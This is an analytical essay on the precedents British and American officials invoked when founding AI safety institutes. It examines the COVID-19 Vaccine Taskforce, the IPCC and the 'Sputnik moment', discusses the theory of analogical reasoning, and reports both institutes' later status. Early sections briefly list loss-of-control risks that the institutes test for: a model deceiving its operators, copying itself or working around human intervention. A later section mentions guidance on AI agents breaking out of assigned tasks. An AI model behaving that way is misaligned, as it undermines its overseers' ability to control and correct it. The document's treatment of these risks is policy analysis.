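# Historical analogies governments invoked when creating AI safety institutes

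## What governments created, and which precedents they named

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks, usually without the power to block a release. Britain launched the first one in November 2023, the United States announced its own the same week, and other governments followed. Because the institutes had no track record, officials compared them to older institutions, including the UN's climate panel and the taskforce that secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The strength of each comparison depends on what the older body did, why it worked, and whether the same conditions hold for AI.

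Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 these were large language models such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and people can use for almost any task involving language, from summarising a contract to writing software. Because the frontier moves, a body that monitors it has to examine each new model afresh. The UK government's founding paper for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), acknowledged that people disagreed about what the term covers, and extended the institute's scope to specialised systems with a high potential for harm.

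The main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might give a model increasingly hard hacking problems and record how far it gets, or repeatedly try to trick it into helping with a chemical weapon after it has refused. The UK government planned to begin with evaluations of misuse (cybercrime, weapons, disinformation), harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or work around human intervention.

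No founder could cite a trial, or even a before-and-after comparison, showing that a body of this kind makes anyone safer, because none had existed before. The most serious harms in view, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a model's help, had not occurred, so there was no accident rate for a new agency to reduce. Testing was also immature. The government warned in the same paper that evaluations might not capture the limits of a model's capabilities or give assurance that safeguards work. Most existing testing took place inside the companies, and outsiders could not verify the results.

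Ministers were fairly open about their uncertainty. On 26 October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, acknowledged in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that some experts think humanity will never lose control of AI, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Four days later the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said in *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe* that some risks were already causing harm but that it was uncertain "if, how, or when" others would materialise. She called doing nothing the greatest risk.

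Sunak argued that companies should not mark their own homework and that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. These arguments support having an independent tester, but they don't settle how to organise it or what should happen after a bad result. An official who needs to answer those questions quickly will naturally look to an existing institution.

### From taskforce to institute

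The British body had four names in twenty-two months. The government first announced it in March 2023, in a refresh of its foreign and security strategy, and committed funding to it on 24 April. Sunak and Donelan launched it as the Foundation Model Taskforce in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Foundation models are the broad class of AI systems that includes ChatGPT. The two ministers modelled the taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce.

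At that point, ministers wanted "sovereign" national capability and wide adoption of AI across the economy as well as safety. They planned to spend the £100 million on AI infrastructure and public-service procurement, and expected the first pilots in public services within six months.

On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, would answer directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* reflected a shift in emphasis towards safety research, listing it as a key focus for him in the coming months, ahead of a global summit that Britain would host later in the year. AI companies had already promised the taskforce early or priority access to their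 models.

On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. Hogarth wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that when he arrived in June, a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants employed a single frontier AI researcher. On 22 September Oliver Dowden said in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly* (2023) that the government hoped to make the taskforce a permanent institution.

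Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October and launched it on 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the launch as putting the taskforce on a permanent footing. Hogarth stayed as chair, and the taskforce's research team became the core of the institute.

The institute kept only the taskforce's research and testing work. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) remained responsible for finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening national capability. The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce therefore dates from a period when the body's job was largely to build and buy.

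In February 2025 the government changed the name once more, to the AI Security Institute.

### What the institute does, and what it may not do

The founding paper gave the institute three functions. It would develop and run evaluations of advanced AI systems. It would do basic safety research, partly because ministers thought evaluations alone could not make AI safe. And it would pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public, who then knew very different amounts about the same models.

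The UK government wrote that its AI safety institute "is not a regulator" and would not determine regulation. The institute's tests were not meant to designate any system as safe, and it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the House of Lords committee on communications and digital matters, Donelan (2023) repeated that the institute was not a regulator and added that it would inform the government's existing approach to AI rules.

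The institute also began without a legal right to access AI models. Its research depended on access to frontier systems, which companies had pledged to the taskforce and which ministers hoped they would extend to the institute. The information channels were voluntary too. The taskforce had been funded and held accountable as an ordinary part of DSIT. The department's top civil servant answered for its spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and ministers answered to Parliament. The institute is still part of that department. The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year to the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

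Sunak wanted countries to work together "to ensure AI systems are safe before they are released", a goal that went well beyond the institute's powers. The institute could test a model before release if the developer agreed, and report its findings to the developer and ministers, but it could not require the developer to delay release.

### The American institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American counterpart at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023 (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards and measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. The department asked it to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments for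 researchers to test for risks (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). In June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept it inside NIST. He directed it to make voluntary agreements with developers, concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*).

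American officials named fewer precedents at the launch than the British had, and the one they tied to the institute was the record of its own parent agency, NIST. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, promised to build on NIST's "long history of producing scientifically grounded definitions, metrics, and frameworks". She also recalled that superpowers in the nuclear age had come together to formulate "global mechanisms of assurance", but she was calling for coordination among countries, not explaining the institute's design.

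Harris cited history only as a warning, saying it had shown that without regulation and strong government oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and the safety of communities. She used this to explain why voluntary commitments from AI companies were only a first step. Neither she nor Raimondo mentioned the Vaccine Taskforce, the climate panel, a drug or aviation regulator, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the European physics laboratory CERN in those speeches.

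### Where the two bodies stand in late 2026

By its own account, Britain's AI Security Institute now has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. It tests leading models before and after launch, and has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. Hogarth is still chair. The institute still gets access to unreleased models by collaborating with the companies that make them.

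The American body is in a much weaker position. It has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, a replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

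The center has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could politicise the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

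The center has still done some public work. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks out of its assigned task. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* credits the center with a part in the work. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the center into law. The House science committee advanced it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

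### The precedents officials named in 2023

Governments invoked the precedents in the table for different purposes. Sunak named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as inspiration for an international report on the state of AI science, and he repeated the point a week later in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He did not offer it as the model for the AI Safety Institute, although the institute was to house the report's secretariat. The founding paper also lists ways to share information, such as a channel for the public to report harms, and ministers noted that several of these had parallels in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety.

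Sunak and Dowden also quoted a statement by AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is not in the table because it compares dangers and does not mention an institution.

Every entry is an official statement. The IAEA, CERN and the regulators of medicines and aviation are missing because they came up in the 2023 debate mainly in press reports of government plans and in advocates' proposals. Such sources can show what officials were considering or what advocates wanted, but they are not a government's own statement of why it acted.

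| Date in 2023 | Speaker | Precedent | What it was meant to support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | UK government | COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, for its success | Foundation Model Taskforce | Official statement (press release) |
| 18 June | UK government | Vaccine Taskforce, for its "agility and delegated authority" | Foundation Model Taskforce | Official statement (press release) |
| 7 September | Hogarth, for the Frontier AI Taskforce | Technology start-ups ("a start-up inside government") | Frontier AI Taskforce | Official statement (progress report) |
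| 7 September | Hogarth, for the Frontier AI Taskforce | General Groves, head of the wartime atomic bomb project | Praise for the taskforce's director and staff | Official statement (passing allusion) |
| 22 September | Dowden | Earlier technologies, regulated only in retrospect | Rules developed in parallel with the technology | Official statement (speech) |
| 26 October, repeated 2 November | Sunak | IPCC | Expert panel and State of AI Science report | Official statement (speeches) |
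| 1 November | Harris | Technology companies without strong oversight | Action beyond voluntary commitments, including legislation | Official statement (speech) |
| 1 November | U.S. Department of Commerce | NIST's history of developing standards | US AI Safety Institute | Official statement (press release) |
| November, Bletchley summit | Raimondo | Superpower cooperation in the nuclear age | Global coordination on AI safety | Official statement (speech) |
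| 2 November | UK government | Processes in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety | The AI Safety Institute's information-sharing work | Official statement (policy paper) |

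## How an analogy can justify a new public body

When British officials named the Vaccine Taskforce or the climate panel in 2023, they were reasoning by analogy. An older body had dealt with a problem, AI seemed to pose a similar problem, and so a similar body might help. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises to reach its conclusion:

1. An older field had problem P.
2. Institution I dealt with P, and it succeeded because conditions C held.
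3. Frontier AI has problem P.
4. Conditions C hold for frontier AI too.
5. Therefore the government should build something like I.

The older field is the source case and frontier AI is the target case. Problem P is the shared feature, which the speaker believes both cases have. Each item in C is an enabling condition, a fact about the source case that its institution needed in order to work. A disanalogy is a difference between the cases that weakens the conclusion. The most damaging disanalogy here is that AI lacks an enabling condition.

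Officials usually state premises 1 and 3 and leave out the other two. Sunak, for example, said that countries had no shared understanding of AI's risks and that the climate panel existed to reach a scientific consensus. He did not explain how the panel had reached one, or why AI researchers could expect to do the same. The government came closer to premise 2 in its June 2023 statement, when it praised the Vaccine Taskforce's "agility and delegated authority", which are reasons a body might succeed.

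The argument depends mostly on the premises it omits. Fire and fraud can both leave a family homeless, and both call for a public response, but a fire brigade would not help with fraud. It helps with fires because neighbours notice them quickly, they mostly stay where they are, and water puts them out.

### Which similarities count

The philosopher Paul Bartha describes a simpler version of the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Two cases are alike in some known respects, the source case has a further feature, and so the target case plausibly has it too. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued for life on other planets largely by listing their similarities to Earth: they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But a long list of similarities gives the conclusion little support if nobody knows whether a moon, for example,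 has anything to do with life.

A similarity can even count against an analogy's conclusion. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is cold like Antarctica, but cold makes life harder. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so ancient Mars is the better candidate for life, although it resembles Antarctica less.

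In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to tell which similarities in an analogy are relevant. She distinguished horizontal relations, the likenesses between the two cases, from vertical relations, which hold between the features within one case. For example, Earth and Mars share a horizontal relation because both have moons, while any causal link between having a moon and supporting life would be a vertical relation.

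Hesse set three conditions for a good analogy in science. The two cases must share observable properties, the properties within each case must be causally related, and the case being explained must not be known to lack the essential properties and causes of the case it is compared with. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. In Hesse's view, they had to give up the analogy once they learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

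Bartha thinks these conditions are on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve properties with the electricity in his laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed rods. Bartha also objects that whether a difference is essential depends on what the analogy is for. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), he instead asks for a clear relationship in the source case that can be generalised. His encyclopedia article turns this into two requirements. There must be a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the further feature (premise 2), and there must be no critical disanalogy that would break the connection in the target (premise 4).

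English law has a good example of both requirements. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable after a customer fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The customer could not have inspected the contents before drinking. A court later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But when a defective crane injured a workman, the court refused to apply it, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift looks much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but the principle's application depended on whether the victim had a chance to check for defects.

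Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. By this definition, the differences between AI and a virus or a reactor do not by themselves invalidate the 2023 comparisons. A government might face the same difficulty in buying a vaccine and testing a language model, even though the two have almost nothing in common.

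Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal rules, so no formula can determine when the relations match. Someone who wants to know whether a precedent supports an AI safety institute has to find out how the older institution worked.

### Dangers, reasons and designs

Governments can compare AI to another danger, or compare a proposed AI body to another institution. Sunak made the first kind of comparison, a risk comparison, when he quoted the statement that ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This implies that governments should take AI seriously, but it doesn't show what kind of body they should create, since the bodies that deal with pandemics and nuclear war have very different jobs. The second kind, an institutional precedent, names an existing or past body as a reason for a new one, or as a design for it.

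In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, Harvard scholars who taught history to officials, discussed the swine flu scare of 1976 as an example of what can happen when a risk comparison replaces a plan. After an outbreak at an American army base, officials recalled the influenza pandemic of 1918, and President Gerald Ford launched a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. Officials could learn from 1918 how bad an outbreak might be, but not whether to vaccinate everyone at once or stockpile the vaccine and wait. Neustadt and May advised officials to list the similarities and differences between past and present, and to separate what they knew from what was unclear and what they presumed.

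Some precedents influence which response a government chooses. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. The memory of Munich, where Britain and France had yielded to Hitler in 1938, gave them a reason to act. The Korean War influenced how they acted. China had entered that war when American forces advanced north, and Khong argued that fear of another Chinese intervention helps explain why President Lyndon Johnson chose gradual escalation over the harsher options presented to him.

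An analogy can give a government a reason to act on AI or a design for its AI institute. The argument that a government responded too slowly to a similar problem in the past is a reason to act, and it supports almost any prompt response. An official who argues that an earlier body succeeded because its head could spend money without the usual approvals is proposing a design to copy, and has to show that the same freedom would help with AI.

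### Justification or decoration

Officials may cite a precedent because it persuaded them, or because it suits a speech about something they have already decided. Timing, design and officials' answers under questioning can help show which. If an analogy first appears after the decision, there is no public evidence that it prompted the decision. If the precedent mattered, the new body should have features that its founders took from the old one and would have been unlikely to choose otherwise. An official who believes in the precedent should also return to it when a parliamentary committee asks why the body exists or why it lacks some power.

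None of these tests is decisive alone. Ministers may discuss a precedent in private for months before anyone mentions it in a speech. Two bodies can look alike because they belong to the same civil service. A witness before a committee may use whichever argument seems most likely to satisfy it. Still, an analogy probably helped justify the new body if it passes all three tests, and probably didn't if it fails all three.

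Khong had to answer sceptics who held that leaders choose historical parallels to sell decisions they have reached on other grounds. He therefore looked at what Johnson's advisers told one another in private, and asked whether the analogies could explain which options they rejected as well as the one they chose. Internal papers of that kind would also be the best evidence about the AI institutes, since public statements provide a weaker test.

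### The "Sputnik moment"

In the foreword to the UK government's founding paper for the AI Safety Institute, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", because people had not expected such rapid progress in a technology they had created. The analogy and the institute's mission both concern surprise, since the paper gives the institute the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI.

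The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Many Americans had assumed that their country led the world in technology, and they understood that a rocket able to put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead across an ocean. US intelligence agencies had expected a Soviet satellite, so the government was less surprised than the public. Two new bodies followed within about a year. The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in February 1958 to fund ambitious military research, and NASA, the civilian space agency, opened that October with the staff and laboratories of an older aeronautics agency.

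Both bodies responded to surprise by building things or paying others to build them. They could do this because the US government was almost the only customer for large rockets, and the engineers who knew how to make them already worked for the armed forces or their contractors. Fear of a hostile rival kept Congress willing to pay. Progress was also easy to recognise, because it was clear whether a satellite had reached orbit.

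Britain in 2023 had few of these advantages. A private American company had released ChatGPT, and most other leading developers were also companies in the United States, an ally. The British government was not their main customer and could not direct their research through its budget. It needed their permission even to test their models. There was also no obvious race to win, because in Donelan's version of the analogy the surprise came from humanity itself rather than from a rival.

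The closest link is with ARPA. DARPA, as it is now called, still traces its origins to Sputnik and describes its purpose as preventing technological surprise, which sounds very like the British institute's mission. But ARPA tried to get to new technologies first, while the institute examines what other people have built. The taskforce of April 2023, which aimed for "sovereign" national capability, was a better match for the bodies created in 1958. By the time Donelan mentioned Sputnik, the government had left the work on national capability with her department and given the institute the testing.

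The analogy does badly on timing because it appeared in November 2023, a little over six months after ministers had launched the taskforce and a week after Sunak had announced the institute. On design, the mission statement repeats the idea of surprise, but the institute's functions show no visible influence from NASA or ARPA. The foreword offers no real evidence on the third test because it wasn't written in answer to a hostile question, though the rest of the paper is suggestive. To explain why the state should test AI models, the government cites the lack of a common standard in companies' own safety research, the need for evaluators who are free of commercial pressure, and the secret knowledge that national security testing requires. It doesn't return to Sputnik, and each of those reasons would be just as strong without the analogy. Donelan's comparison gave readers a reason to feel urgency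 but offered no guidance on what to build.

### Do such comparisons change minds?

A decorative analogy could still matter if it made voters or members of Parliament readier to support an institute. There is some evidence from other subjects that figures of speech can shift policy views. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's review of metaphors for AI for the Institute for Law & AI, cites a 2011 experiment about crime. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures resembling public health policy. The effect was limited, since most of the "virus" group still preferred law and order.

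The closest experiment on AI is Hou, Hao and colleagues' *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They recruited 900 people in the United States and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most of them read articles about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version used human terms (nobody understands "how they think") and the other avoided them (nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them"). The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on almost every question.

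Another 97 participants read three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Their opinions changed on some questions. They became more negative about AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. They also lost some confidence that testing can make AI safe, a change for which the same ratio was about 37.

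The nuclear comparison was a small part of a long and alarming text, so it would be a mistake to credit it with these changes. The finding about testing is even less certain. Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading, and they compared this group's members only with their own earlier answers, so some of the drop may come from the questions. If the drop is real, it is a problem for anyone who uses frightening comparisons to promote an institute whose main job is testing. Neither experiment examined the effect of a speaker naming an older institution, and neither used officials as subjects.

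### Objections and replies

Officials naturally pick precedents that worked, as when the April 2023 announcement cited the Vaccine Taskforce for its success. But a single success can't show which features caused it. That would require knowing about similar bodies that failed, and what would have happened without the successful one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some of the scholars it covers admit this weakness, since they have only one case to learn from and cannot know how history would have gone otherwise.

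People may also remember the source case as simpler than it was. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, a historian's essay from RWTH Aachen University, warns against the popular story that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If that story is too simple, premise 2 can fail regardless of what is claimed about AI.

The obvious remedy is to study failures too, as many of the scholars in Hatz's review do. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, by one account because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals won't accept an arrangement that freezes one country's lead. British and American officials also cited failures in 2023, as when Harris warned about technology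 companies without strong oversight, but they used them as reasons to act. None of the precedents in the table above is a failed institution whose mistakes the new one should avoid.

A second difficulty is that another speaker can always choose a different precedent. Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and found that they direct attention to different policies. Comparing AI to a product suggests product safety law, while comparing it to a strategic asset like a nuclear weapon raises worries about arms races and proliferation. He adds that people who propose an IAEA, an IPCC or a CERN for AI implicitly compare AI with the older body's subject, which affects their view of what needs governing and whether a new organisation is feasible. The suggestions in a Rockefeller Foundation essay include a drug regulator for AI, a film ratings body for AI and a supreme court for algorithms.

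The technologies people compare AI to differ just as much. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that governing physical assets differs in important ways from governing non-physical ones. A government that compares AI to uranium will look for a material to control, while one that compares it to encryption software will expect copies to spread whatever it does. RAND, which published the study, notes that people already use such analogies to justify models of governance.

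A clearly superior rival analogy can defeat an analogical argument, according to Bartha in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so an official who relies on one precedent should say why it fits better than the others. British ministers partly avoided this problem by using the Vaccine Taskforce as the precedent for their AI taskforce and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the precedent for a scientific report. These precedents don't compete with each other, but both compete with the drug regulator, which would have led to a body with the power to refuse approval.

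Defenders of analogy reply that its main use is to produce options, and Hatz argues that much of the criticism misses this. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry between states and examples of what to avoid, and it makes it easier to discuss ambitious ideas that would otherwise sound naive. None of these uses requires AI to be much like a bomb, and sometimes researchers learn from the differences. This is a good defence of studying precedents, but it applies less well to a minister's announcement, which presents one option that the government has already chosen. Hatz also reviewed only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so most of their authors presumably thought the comparison worthwhile.

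A stronger reply is that governments in 2023 had little other evidence, because they could not test an institution that did not yet exist. Other fields accept analogy in this position. Archaeologists who found odd marks on the necks of ancient Peruvian pots learned that potters in Peru today use such marks to identify their own work when they share a kiln. The archaeologists could not ask the original potters, so this comparison may be the best evidence they will ever have of what the marks were for.

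How strong an analogy must be also depends on the conclusion it supports. Bartha separates arguments that make a conclusion probable from arguments that only show it deserves investigation, and a standard textbook rule is that an analogy is more plausible when its conclusion is weaker. The conclusion that a government should set up a body to test AI models and see what it finds is a weak one. The British institute had no power over releases, and the government could close it if it proved useless, so a rough precedent might be enough to justify it. The same precedent would be a poor basis for a law banning companies from selling a model without the state's approval.

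This defence weakens as the new body builds up a record. Franklin listed the similarities between lightning and laboratory electricity, then called for an experiment. The British institute has been running for about three years, and its record is now better evidence of what such a body can do than the record of any older institution.

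## The Vaccine Taskforce and the "start-up inside government"

British ministers compared their AI body with the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce on the day they announced its first £100 million, before they had chosen a chair or settled its purpose. On timing, this precedent is far stronger than the Sputnik comparison. Over the following months the AI body's mission changed almost completely, but ministers kept citing the same precedent.

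In April 2023 the AI taskforce's mission was mainly economic. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* cited research suggesting that widespread use of foundation models could triple the growth rate of national productivity. Ministers wanted the models to be safe partly so that businesses and the public would trust them enough to use them. The ministers did not explain what had made the Vaccine Taskforce a success, but the comparison made some sense. The Vaccine Taskforce had used public money to get a new technology from private companies to the public, and had paid for British factories. The AI taskforce was similarly going to invest in infrastructure and buy AI for public services.

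In June the UK government said it wanted to copy the Vaccine Taskforce's "agility and delegated authority", which would let the chair and staff make decisions quickly. Two months earlier, ministers had cited the Taskforce to justify a body that would help hospitals and schools adopt AI. They were now citing it to justify a body that would study whether AI was dangerous, although all that either job had in common with buying vaccines was a need for speed.

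In September Ian Hogarth, the chair, opened the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report by calling the taskforce "a start-up inside government". The report did not mention the Vaccine Taskforce. Five days later he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *Large language models* (2023). When Baroness Harding asked about the taskforce's objectives, he said the core one was "state capacity", by which he meant the government's own ability to understand and test frontier AI.

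When asked what his organisation was for, Hogarth, its chair, used the regulation of fertility treatment to explain his answer, rather than the Vaccine Taskforce, the precedent ministers had given him. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, had just told the committee that Britain had twelve years to work out its rules between the first in vitro fertilisation in 1978 and the law of 1990, with a report by the philosopher Mary Warnock in between. Hogarth argued that Britain managed this well because its universities and public bodies understood the science. In AI, many of the leading academics had left for private companies. This is a good argument for hiring experts, but it does not depend on the example of the Vaccine Taskforce.

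### How the Vaccine Taskforce worked

The idea for the taskforce came from Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. By late March 2020 he thought the health department was too busy to lead the search for a vaccine, which would involve research and manufacturing as well as buying. Jones (2025), in *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones*, told the public inquiry into the pandemic that Vallance asked the prime minister's chief adviser for support by WhatsApp on 24 March and got it at once. By the next day the head of the civil service had agreed that the business department should lead. Jones, then a director in that department, drew up the first outline within three days of Vallance's message.

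Her team was small and knew little about the drug industry. In May Boris Johnson, the prime minister, asked Kate Bingham, an investor in biotechnology companies, to take over as chair. *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2025) lists the conditions she set before accepting: a clear mandate, a direct line to the prime minister, a base in the business department with rapid decisions, a dedicated budget, a six-month term, and control over the taskforce's communications. The government largely agreed. She took no pay and left in December.

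Although Bingham had a direct line to Johnson, she recalled having little contact with him beyond occasional messages, and she briefed the business secretary most weekends. The direct line probably mattered mainly because it showed everyone else in government that she had the prime minister's support.

Johnson gave Bingham three objectives: to secure vaccines for the UK, to see that they were distributed fairly around the world, and to prepare the country for future pandemics. She turned these into seven goals for the end of the year, each with a page of measurable targets. One was to buy rights to a range of vaccines that could protect the most vulnerable people by the first half of 2021. Johnson also hoped that the first successful vaccine would have a British flag on it, but Bingham told him that her job was to find one that worked, wherever it came from. Her answer arguably makes the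 taskforce a weaker precedent for "sovereign" AI, which ministers cited it to support in 2023, although she also had instructions to build up manufacturing at home.

The government sped up approval of the taskforce's spending by shortening reviews and reducing the number of people who had to agree, without abolishing the usual checks. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), officials still had to write a full business case for every investment, and the department's accounting officer, the civil servant who answers to Parliament for its money, had to assess it. The Treasury let the department put up to £150 million into a single investment without separate Treasury approval, up from £70 million. A committee that normally took four weeks to decide now took seven to nine days. Larger investments then went to a new panel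 of four ministers, who could settle them in one meeting. By 8 December 2020 the panel had met six times and approved every vaccine contract.

The taskforce's most unusual step was to buy vaccines before a regulator had approved them. Health officials normally wait for approval. Bingham had told Johnson that Britain would have to pay before anyone knew which vaccines worked, or it would have none ready when approval came. In April 2020, about 190 candidates were in development around the world. Officials removed those that could not start clinical trials that year, which left about 50. They cut these to 23 based on each candidate's likely effect on the immune system and whether the company could deliver what it promised, then chose 12 for detailed checks.

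Buying several candidates makes sense when each one will probably fail. If five vaccines each have an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the buyer has about an 83% chance of getting at least one that works. The true figure is lower because real vaccines against the same virus can fail for the same reason. The taskforce reduced this problem by buying different types of vaccine from different companies.

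By 8 December the government had signed five contracts for 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It had agreed to pay £914 million of that before any regulator approved the products, and only one contract provided for a full refund if the vaccine failed. It had also agreed to cover some legal claims against the manufacturers, with no upper limit in four of the five contracts. In June the department had put the chance of getting a successful vaccine and deploying it on schedule at between 26% and 77%.

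### What it achieved, and why

The medicines regulator approved the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the first patients received it six days later, earlier than in any other European country. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) put the taskforce's funding to March 2022 at £4.6 billion, mostly for vaccines, out of £8.3 billion for the whole programme. It cited an official estimate that vaccination may have prevented up to 128,000 deaths and 262,000 hospital admissions by the end of September 2021. *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns* (Markson, 2022) reported that the auditors considered the programme good value for money and that it had so far cost less than budgeted.

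The government committed £93 million to expand a vaccine manufacturing centre and open it a year early, but by August 2020 officials expected it to open only two or three months early. Public Health England, which helped to run the country's other vaccination programmes, complained that the taskforce's senior groups lacked people who had delivered vaccines to patients. The agency was not regularly represented at that level until September.

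The taskforce was also only one of several causes of the success. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett, the judge who chairs the Covid inquiry, credited the taskforce's "excellent work" and the willingness to pay before results were known. She also credited decades of research into vaccine technology, Britain's existing network for clinical trials, and a regulator that found quicker ways to assess the evidence. Copying the taskforce alone would not give a government these other advantages.

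Britain's Therapeutics Taskforce, which looked for treatments during the same pandemic, offers a rough comparison. It sat inside the health department. In closing arguments at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), one speaker called the therapeutics programme slower and more bureaucratic than the vaccine programme, which had enjoyed "the highest possible priority, independence and funding". If that is right, the priority and money behind the vaccine programme made much of the difference, since both programmes had a taskforce. But the speaker was arguing that the state had failed people with weak immune systems, and treatments may have been harder to find than vaccines. The wider search for treatments also produced results. Hallett noted that a British trial identified dexamethasone, a cheap anti-inflammatory drug, as a treatment that had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in the UK by March 2021.

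### Blair and Hague's comparison

The former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague drew the analogy more carefully in a joint report on AI, published on 13 June 2023, five days before ministers announced Hogarth's appointment. Unlike the official announcements, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) set out where the two taskforces were alike and where they differed. Blair and Hague were advocates outside the government, so their report isn't evidence of why ministers had chosen the precedent in April.

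They found that both taskforces had to work fast, prepare for a very uncertain future, and work closely with companies.

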